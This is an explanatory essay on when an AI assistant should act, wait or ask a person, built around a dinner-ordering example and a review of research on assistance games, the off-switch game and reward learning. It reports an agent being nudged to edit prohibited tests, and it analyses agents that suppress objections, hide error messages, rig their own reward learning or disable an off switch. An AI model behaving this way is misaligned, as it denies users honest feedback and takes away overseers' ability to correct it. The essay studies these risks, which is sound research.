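Sawarni and colleagues withheld review at random, tossing a coin for each tool call to decide whether a stronger model reviewed it. Their design comes from mobile health research, where a *micro-randomized trial* makes a new random choice each time an app could intervene. One set of runs can then show where an intervention helps. With an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5 in the simulated shop, reviewing requests to read data had an average effect close to zero, but reviewing only those that fetched account details had a positive effect.

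Sawarni and colleagues also used coin tosses to find out when an agent is most easily persuaded to break a rule. An agent based on Qwen3.5 Flash had up to six attempts at each coding problem, and some problems had contradictory tests. After each of the first five failures, a coin toss decided whether the agent received a neutral note or a message encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules prohibited. The message raised the rate of rule-breaking by an estimated 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and 9.4 points (interval 2.9 to 15.9) after the fifth, when one attempt remained. The effect was 5.7 points when at least 80% of the tests already passed, and close to zero when fewer than half did.

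The models in these experiments were fairly small, and stronger ones may behave differently. The results still suggest spreading random interventions over many situations, because an average can hide the moments that matter. The same approach is harder with people because they can remember earlier occasions when help didn't come.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when an AI withholds advice. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions. One group got advice on every decision, while the other got it on only some, chosen at random. The advice was equally good in both groups, and participants never learned whether it was right. Withholding some advice made people who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the rest, apparently because they had less advice to weigh against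 their own judgment. Among people who rated their expertise low, acceptance tended to fall.

If dinner users respond similarly, withholding on Tuesday could change whether they cancel on Wednesday. The Tuesday request would still be genuine, but the cancellation rate on ordinary evenings would partly reflect the experiment. Developers could measure this effect by comparing users whose assistants sometimes withhold the action with users whose assistants never do.

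### Who goes without help

On the 40 withheld evenings, the dinner user has to ask for 24 dinners they would otherwise have received automatically, but they are spared 16 orders they didn't want, 12 of which they wouldn't have cancelled. The experiment inconveniences the user little, and the same user benefits when the assistant stops ordering at weekends. In a hospital, the women without a score take the extra risk, while later patients get most of the benefit.

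Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to hold anyone out can be the less ethical choice, since everyone may then receive a less accurate score. That argument is strongest where the outcome isn't life-threatening and ordinary care is already good, as in their example of tooth decay. They agree that in some settings it would be unacceptable for even one person to go without a score. In their formula, $k_1$ is then infinite, no holdout size is worthwhile, and the hospital must use a less accurate score.

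An assistant that calls for help after a fall belongs in that category, as does a thermostat that keeps a frail person's home warm. Withholding is also least informative for people who have trouble asking. If someone can request heat on only one in ten of the cold mornings when they want it, their silence on the other nine can be mistaken for contentment, so they go cold without developers learning what they wanted. Developers can restrict random withholding to cases where asking is easy and a delay does little harm. They can also get a user's agreement in advance without revealing when the withholding will happen.

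### Delaying, drafting and asking

Sometimes delaying the action would give the same information as withholding it. The dinner user asks at seven, so an assistant that holds its six o'clock order until a quarter past seven on random evenings would see every request made on those evenings. A forgetful user would still get dinner, but later. The assistant would also see how they react to an unrequested order, though they may react differently to a late dinner than to an early one. A delay until half past six would inconvenience the user less but reveal almost nothing about this user.

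Preparing in secret would inconvenience the user even less. The assistant could choose a restaurant and fill the basket without telling the user, then place the order only if they ask. This gives up some of the time saved by acting first, but the assistant can still see whether the user asks. It would work for an email draft or a piece of code, which a computer can prepare and discard without anyone noticing. It wouldn't work for heating, because the user would notice the bedroom getting warmer. If the assistant instead shows the user a draft order to approve, tapping "confirm" shows that they accept the offer, but they might not have thought of dinner without it.

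The assistant could also ask users what they want, but *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* gives reason to doubt their answers. Fifty people who write email at work each made 15 choices between two imagined emails, picking the one they would rather have an AI draft. The effort of writing an email predicted their choices and its urgency did not, yet they ranked urgency as the most important factor. A rule based on their rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 61.3% for a rule based on the choices themselves and 58.9% for one that weighted every factor equally.

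People in the study also mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave at the time and 66% of those they gave afterward, but most of that difference is because the later answers each covered nearly three times as many themes. The choices were also answers to hypothetical questions, since nobody had a real email to send. The results are therefore a better argument against asking people to explain their preferences than against asking about a particular case. A question like "Would you have ordered dinner tonight?" is closer to the study's choices than to its rankings, which are more like "Do you prefer us to order when you're busy?"

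Even a specific question interrupts the user and may make them think of dinner. Asking the next morning avoids influencing that evening's decision but relies on memory. Asking afterward may be the only option when withholding the action is unacceptable. For example, a fall alarm should call for help every time, and someone can later ask the person whether they would have called for help themselves.

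## When an agent should wait to learn what a person wants

Developers who withhold an assistant's action at random decide how often it waits. An assistant that plans ahead can also choose to wait, because what it learns by waiting tonight may improve its decisions on later evenings.

Suppose the assistant is considering a standing order for dinner. The user wants dinner either every evening or never, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that they want it every evening. (The 60% is now the assistant's confidence in a single fact, whereas in earlier examples it was the share of evenings when the user wanted dinner.) Each dinner is worth +1 if the user wants it and −1 if they don't. If the assistant waits one evening, it scores 0 for that evening but learns which is true by seeing whether the user asks for dinner.

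Over $N$ evenings, ordering every time earns an average of $0.6N - 0.4N = 0.2N$. Waiting on the first evening earns an average of $0.6(N-1)$, because the assistant then orders on the remaining evenings only if the order is welcome. Ordering every time is better for a single evening, but waiting is better for two or more. Over 30 evenings, waiting earns an average of 17.4 and ordering every time earns 6. If developers score the assistant one evening at a time, it therefore has no reason to wait.

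A confident assistant needs longer to recover the cost. If the chance that the order is welcome is 95%, ordering every time earns $0.9N$ and waiting once earns $0.95(N-1)$, so waiting wins only beyond 19 evenings. In general, if the chance is $p$ and at least one half, waiting wins when

$$N > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Ordering also produces evidence, since the user can object. If they always object to the first unwelcome dinner, the assistant learns as much by ordering as by waiting and gains an expected 0.2 that evening instead of nothing, so waiting is never better. Now suppose each unwelcome dinner has a 25% chance of drawing an objection, after which the assistant stops. Unwelcome orders then continue for about four evenings on average, for an expected loss of $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$. Waiting for one evening gives up a welcome dinner 60% of the time, an expected loss of 0.6. Waiting is still better,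 but over 30 evenings its advantage shrinks from 11.4 to about 1. At 95% confidence, the expected loss is only 0.2 from unwelcome orders and 0.95 from waiting, so ordering is better however long the arrangement lasts. Waiting could be better only if the chance of an objection were below about 5%.

These figures apply when an evening of waiting is wasted. If the user can ask at seven and still get dinner, waiting only delays the meal. The figures also require silence to prove that the order is unwelcome. If a user who would welcome the order asks on only half of evenings, one silent evening lowers the chance that it is welcome from 60% to 43%, and the assistant may have to wait again.

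An assistant can sometimes learn by watching what a person does before they ask for anything. *MindZero* (2026) tests this in a simulated building task, where a helper has to work out which two colored blocks someone means to put together. If the helper takes too long to infer the goal, it has little left to help with, but if it commits early to the wrong goal, undoing the mistake can take a lot of time.

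### When the user is still finding out

An agent learns less by waiting if the user doesn't yet know what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies a person who repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and learns from the results how good each one is. A robot that tries to help sees the person's choices but never the results.

One version of the problem, the *preemptive* mode, matches the dinner assistant's position. The robot moves first in every round and either picks an arm itself or lets the person pick. It sees what the person would choose only when it lets them choose, but the person learns from every result, including those of arms the robot picked.

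Chan and colleagues trained neural networks to play the robot's part with simulated people over 50 rounds. Each of the four arms gave a reward of 1 or 0 with a fixed probability, which the person didn't know at first. In the preemptive mode, the networks learned a strategy with three stages. The robot first *explored*, picking arms evenly so that the person could find out how good each one was. Then it *observed*, letting the person pick. For the remaining rounds it *exploited* what it had seen by picking the arm it judged best. When the simulated person already knew the probabilities and made only occasional mistakes, the learned strategy had no exploring stage.

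A dinner assistant following this strategy would order from several restaurants, stop ordering for a while to see which one the user chose, and then order from that one. Early orders would help the user find out what they like, and waiting would be most informative after the user had tried a few places.

An assistant that ignores this learning can make a mistake permanent. Suppose the user knows how good the local pizza is, tries a new curry house that is usually better, and gets a bad meal. They now favor pizza, so an assistant that always orders whatever the user has chosen most often will soon order pizza too. Nobody tries the curry again, so neither the user nor the assistant gets evidence that would correct the mistake. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen with a person who always picks whatever has done best so far.

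They also prove a limit on how well a robot can do with little information. Suppose $K$ options are equally likely to be the best, and the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most $f$. The person's choices must then have supplied at least

$$(1-f)\log_2 K - 1$$

bits of information about which option is best. For 16 restaurants and a 5% error rate, that is 2.8 bits. A yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, so the assistant would need at least three answers, and evenings when it orders first supply none. In the experiments, pairs lost less reward when the person's first five choices carried more information about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82).

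The robot also needs a roughly correct model of how the person chooses. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward over 50 rounds in the paper's main setting, where the robot sees the person's choice each round before deciding whether to follow it.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows what is best |
|---|---|---|
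| Best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a choice after a good result, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors options that could still turn out to be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |

The person in the second row is a poor learner alone but the easiest to help, because the robot can tell from each choice exactly how the last one turned out. The person's habit of switching after one bad result is less useful in the preemptive mode, where their choices always take effect and a switch can mean a worse dinner. In this mode too, a robot that wrongly assumed the person already knew what was best did more harm than good in almost every case.

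All of these people were simulated. In a later review, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, one of the paper's authors still thinks modeling people's learning is important but worries that the setting may be too simple to be interesting. The author also writes that a test on real human data would have made the paper a lot stronger.

### Letting the person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a more general argument for waiting. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is $U$. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which earns $U$, or switch itself off, which earns 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues,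 2017) emphasizes that the game covers any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human. Acting at once could mean disabling an off switch, or ordering dinner before the user can refuse it.

A person who always chooses correctly will allow the action only when $U$ is positive. Waiting therefore earns an average of $E[\max(U,0)]$, and its advantage over the robot's best alternative is

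$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],\,0) \;\ge\; 0.$$

For one evening of the standing order, waiting yields 0.6 and acting yields 0.2, so $\Delta$ is 0.4. At 95% confidence, $\Delta$ is 0.05. The advantage of waiting disappears only if the robot is certain whether the action is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the decision theory theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone acting alone.

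The robot in this argument cares about what is good for the person and can ask without any loss. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) reports that later work has shown the main results depend on feedback involving no such loss. If the loss from asking about a single dinner exceeds $\Delta$, the assistant should decide without asking.

#### When the person makes mistakes

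The argument also assumes that the person chooses well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Suppose the dinner user answers correctly with probability $q$, whether or not dinner is welcome. Waiting then earns $0.6q - 0.4(1-q) = q - 0.4$, which is more than 0.2 only if $q$ is above 60%. If the assistant is 95% confident that dinner is welcome, $q$ has to be above 95%. With equal stakes, an assistant inclined to act should ask only if the user is more likely to be right than the assistant is.

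Overconfidence is dangerous because it can lead an assistant to act when it should ask. Suppose an assistant takes silence for approval and estimates that the user wants 90% of the dinners it orders, when the true share is 60%. If the user answers correctly 80% of the time, the assistant should ask, but it will consider itself more reliable than the user and order without asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people sometimes choose badly, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

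Obeying isn't always best for an agent that is unsure what a person wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites research by Milli and colleagues in which an agent that acts on someone's underlying preferences can do better than one that follows their literal instructions, if the person isn't perfectly rational. A good model of the person can therefore justify overruling them, but an agent may also think it is justified when its model is bad.

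Suppose a wanted order is worth 1, an unwanted order is worth −1, and the assistant is 60% confident that the user wants the order. The user misses 30% of messages but answers the rest correctly. If the assistant asks and orders only after a yes, it averages $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. If it asks and orders unless it gets a no, it averages $0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.48$. Both beat ordering without asking, which averages 0.2. At 95% confidence, the averages are 0.67 for ordering only after a yes, 0.94 for ordering unless it gets a no, and 0.90 for ordering without asking. The assistant should therefore still ask, as long as it goes ahead when the user doesn't answer.

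#### When the assistant knows something the person doesn't

Even a perfectly rational person may lack information. In an example by Garber and colleagues, a user wants to delete some files. Their computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and the assistant has a piece of code that works properly on only one of them. The user knows which system they have, and the assistant knows which code it has. The four combinations are equally likely:

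| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer has the old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer has the new system** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user can't tell which code they are approving, so they do best to approve it only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code at once and waits only with the new code. If the assistant could pass on everything it had observed, the user could make every decision with no loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person only some of the missing information, or giving the assistant less information, can make the assistant wait less often.

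### Could an agent come to prefer silence?

An assistant that cares about the user's welfare has a reason to hear from them. An assistant with a different score might do better by keeping them quiet. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent's score depends on the signals people send, and objections lower it.
2. Some actions make objections rarer without making people better off.
3. Training or planning gives the agent credit for having fewer objections.
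4. Nothing else in the score outweighs the gain.

If all four hold, the agent will come to favor actions that keep people silent.

Objections lower the score in some real systems, such as the simple version of Cursor's rule, which deducts a quarter of a point for a rejected suggestion. An agent could also act in ways that make objections rarer. Suppose the dinner assistant gains a point for each order the user keeps and loses one for each cancellation. It orders dinner on 1,000 evenings, and the user doesn't want 400 of the dinners. If the assistant notifies the user promptly, they cancel 100 orders and the score is 800. If it notifies them only when the food is almost at the door, they cancel 20 orders and the score rises to 960, but they receive 380 unwanted dinners instead of 300.

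Whether the agent gets credit for the user's silence depends on its design. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) discusses a hypothetical assistant trained to maximize a user's total satisfaction, which may steer people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, an action can still change what they want later, but the assistant earns no reward for that change. Separate ratings don't fully solve the problem for the dinner assistant, because a late notification makes the user less likely to cancel that same evening.

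The gain also has to be large enough to matter. According to *REALab* (2020), an agent that plans ahead has more to gain from a large, lasting change to a feedback channel, such as replacing user ratings with a permanent top score, than from a small or temporary one. Developers may also find a large, lasting change easier to block in advance. Late notifications are a small change, and a user who gets too many unwanted dinners may complain the next day or delete the app.

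*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes an agent that installs software and learns from people who see only part of the result. The agent can get better feedback by hiding error messages than by letting people see a failure. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which optimizing for human feedback taught language models to mislead people. Those experiments show that training can reward an agent for corrupting its feedback, but they don't test whether an assistant would act early to prevent a request.

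### Learning a goal while pursuing it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe the danger more exactly. They study agents that pursue a goal while still learning what it is. A *reward function* $R$ gives a value to everything that could happen, and a *learning process* $\rho$ gives each possible reward function a probability based on the full history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent expects to learn,

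$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\sum_R P(R \mid h,\rho)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, whatever has happened so far. Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the agent can push what it learns toward a goal that is easier to achieve.

A stronger condition requires the right reward function to depend only on facts about the environment $\mu$, which the history can reveal but not change:

$$P(R \mid h,\rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

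A process that meets this condition is *uninfluenceable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can be influenceable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if it wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded for losing instead. Each color still has a 50% chance of being the one whose victory earns the reward, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

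One of the paper's experiments bears closely on the concern about missing feedback. A simulated agent can collect money, worth 10 if it should become a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if it should become a doctor. It can first ask a parent which career to follow. If it doesn't ask, the learning process gives each career a probability of one half. When both parents would answer "doctor", the agent learns to take the money without asking, because the answer would give it a less rewarding goal. By its own calculation, taking the money earns 4.9, which is half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move. Judged by the career its parents would have named, taking the money earns −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

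#### Why a correct model of silence removes the incentive

A dinner assistant that reads silence as approval has a riggable learning process, because it can raise its estimate by making objections harder. An assistant that correctly models why people are silent can't do this. Return to the standing order with a 60% chance of being welcome, and suppose that 25% of users who don't want it object after a prompt notification and 5% after a late one:

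| | Chance of silence | Belief that the order is welcome, after silence | Average belief, with a correct model | Average belief, if silence counts as approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt notification** | 90% | 67% | 60% | 90% |
| **Late notification** | 98% | 61% | 60% | 98% |

With a correct model, silence raises the assistant's belief that the user wants the order by less when the assistant has made objections unlikely. An objection lowers that belief to zero, and the average over silence and objection, weighted by their probabilities, stays at 60%. In general, an agent can't expect evidence it hasn't seen to move its belief in a chosen direction, so the assistant can control only how much it learns. If it cares about the user's welfare and prompt notifications have no downside, it has a reason to send them, because finding out that the order is unwelcome lets it stop.

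The reply depends on the assistant's model being right, and a log of orders and cancellations alone can't show how often unhappy users object. If the assistant also uses the 25% figure for late notifications, its average belief rises to 65%. The assistant didn't plan this increase, since it calculates that the average should stay at 60%, but its estimates are still too favorable.

The reply also applies only to agents that value what is good for the person. If an agent is penalized for cancellations, an accurate model of the user's silence helps it find better ways to prevent them. The reply concerns beliefs about a fixed fact, so it does not rule out an assistant that changes the user's tastes.

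Armstrong and colleagues propose making any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the goal as what people would have said under some fixed policy. In their illustration, the agent should maximize the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. For the dinner assistant, this could mean satisfying the requests the user would have made if it had waited. The assistant would then gain nothing by preventing a request, since the request would still count. But when the assistant orders first, the user never makes those requests, so the assistant still lacks data on what they would have been.

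Preventing an assistant from rigging its own learning process also makes the assistant harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) raises the similar concern that the known ways to remove the incentive to tamper with feedback either require demanding forms of reasoning or limit the user's ability to correct a badly specified reward.

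#### Accidental and rewarded suppression

An assistant can keep people from making requests without having any incentive to do so. An early dinner prevents a request as a side effect, and the assistant's score may be the same whether or not the user would have asked. The assistant is rewarded for preventing requests only if their absence itself improves its score, as with the assistant that looked for the rule with the fewest requests and cancellations.

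Developers can test whether a score rewards silence by keeping the dinners the same, making it harder to object, and checking whether the score rises. The dinner assistant's score rises from 800 to 960 when notifications arrive late, so it rewards silence. Developers need to replace such a score, because more data about what works would only teach the assistant to suppress objections more effectively. If an assistant suppresses objections only by accident, developers can keep the score and collect the missing signals, for example by withholding some orders at random.

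Hiding information isn't always a sign of a bad score. Emmons and colleagues study *assistance games*, in which a person and an assistant share a reward but the assistant doesn't know at first what the person wants. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that this arrangement removes incentives for deception. In one example by Emmons and colleagues, the best assistant turns on error messages because the user needs to know, before running an experiment, whether an installation failed.

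But Emmons and colleagues find cases in which an assistant with the right goal should limit what the user sees. It might hide software versions that it knows won't work, if it has no other way to warn the user. It might disguise the options to find out which kind the user prefers. Or it might show a short summary instead of a full manual. In their example, one setting of a command is better than the other by either 1 or 7 points. The manual gives the exact difference, while the summary shows only which setting is better. For a user who makes more mistakes when the difference looks small, the average result is about 3.93 with the summary, compared with 3.86 with the manual.

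### Results that assume the person moves first

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistance game that repeats over $T$ rounds. In each round, the person has some preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, then acts itself, and both receive the same reward. The paper gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for this setting. The pair earns at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The average shortfall per round therefore halves with about 16 times as many rounds, or with only four times as many if the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share.

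Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how an assistant can misread someone even after letting them act. A person and a robot each have one block left to add to a structure. The person wants either both blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. If they want both at the side, they must put their own block there. If they want one of each, either position will do, so a literal-minded robot assumes they would choose the side half the time. Let $b$ be the robot's initial belief that they want both at the side. After seeing a block placed there, its belief becomes

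$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ is below one third, this is still less than one half, so the robot puts its own block on top. If the person starts with the top instead, the robot puts its block at the side. Either way, someone who wants both blocks at the side can't get that structure.

The robot can solve this by assuming that the person chooses with the robot's reaction in mind. Someone who wanted one block in each position would put theirs on top, because that makes their goal obvious. A block at the side therefore signals the other goal, and the robot can put its own block there too. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning removes all doubt about the person's goal in one step, for games in which sending such a signal doesn't leave the person worse off. The proof assumes a highly rational person, and they tested the approach in simulation.

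In both papers, the person acts first in every round, so the assistant never prevents the action it needs to learn from. The assistant in the repeated game also sees the reward after each round, whereas a dinner assistant doesn't observe how much the user enjoyed the curry. These methods could help a dinner assistant interpret a request after waiting for one, but not decide whether to wait.
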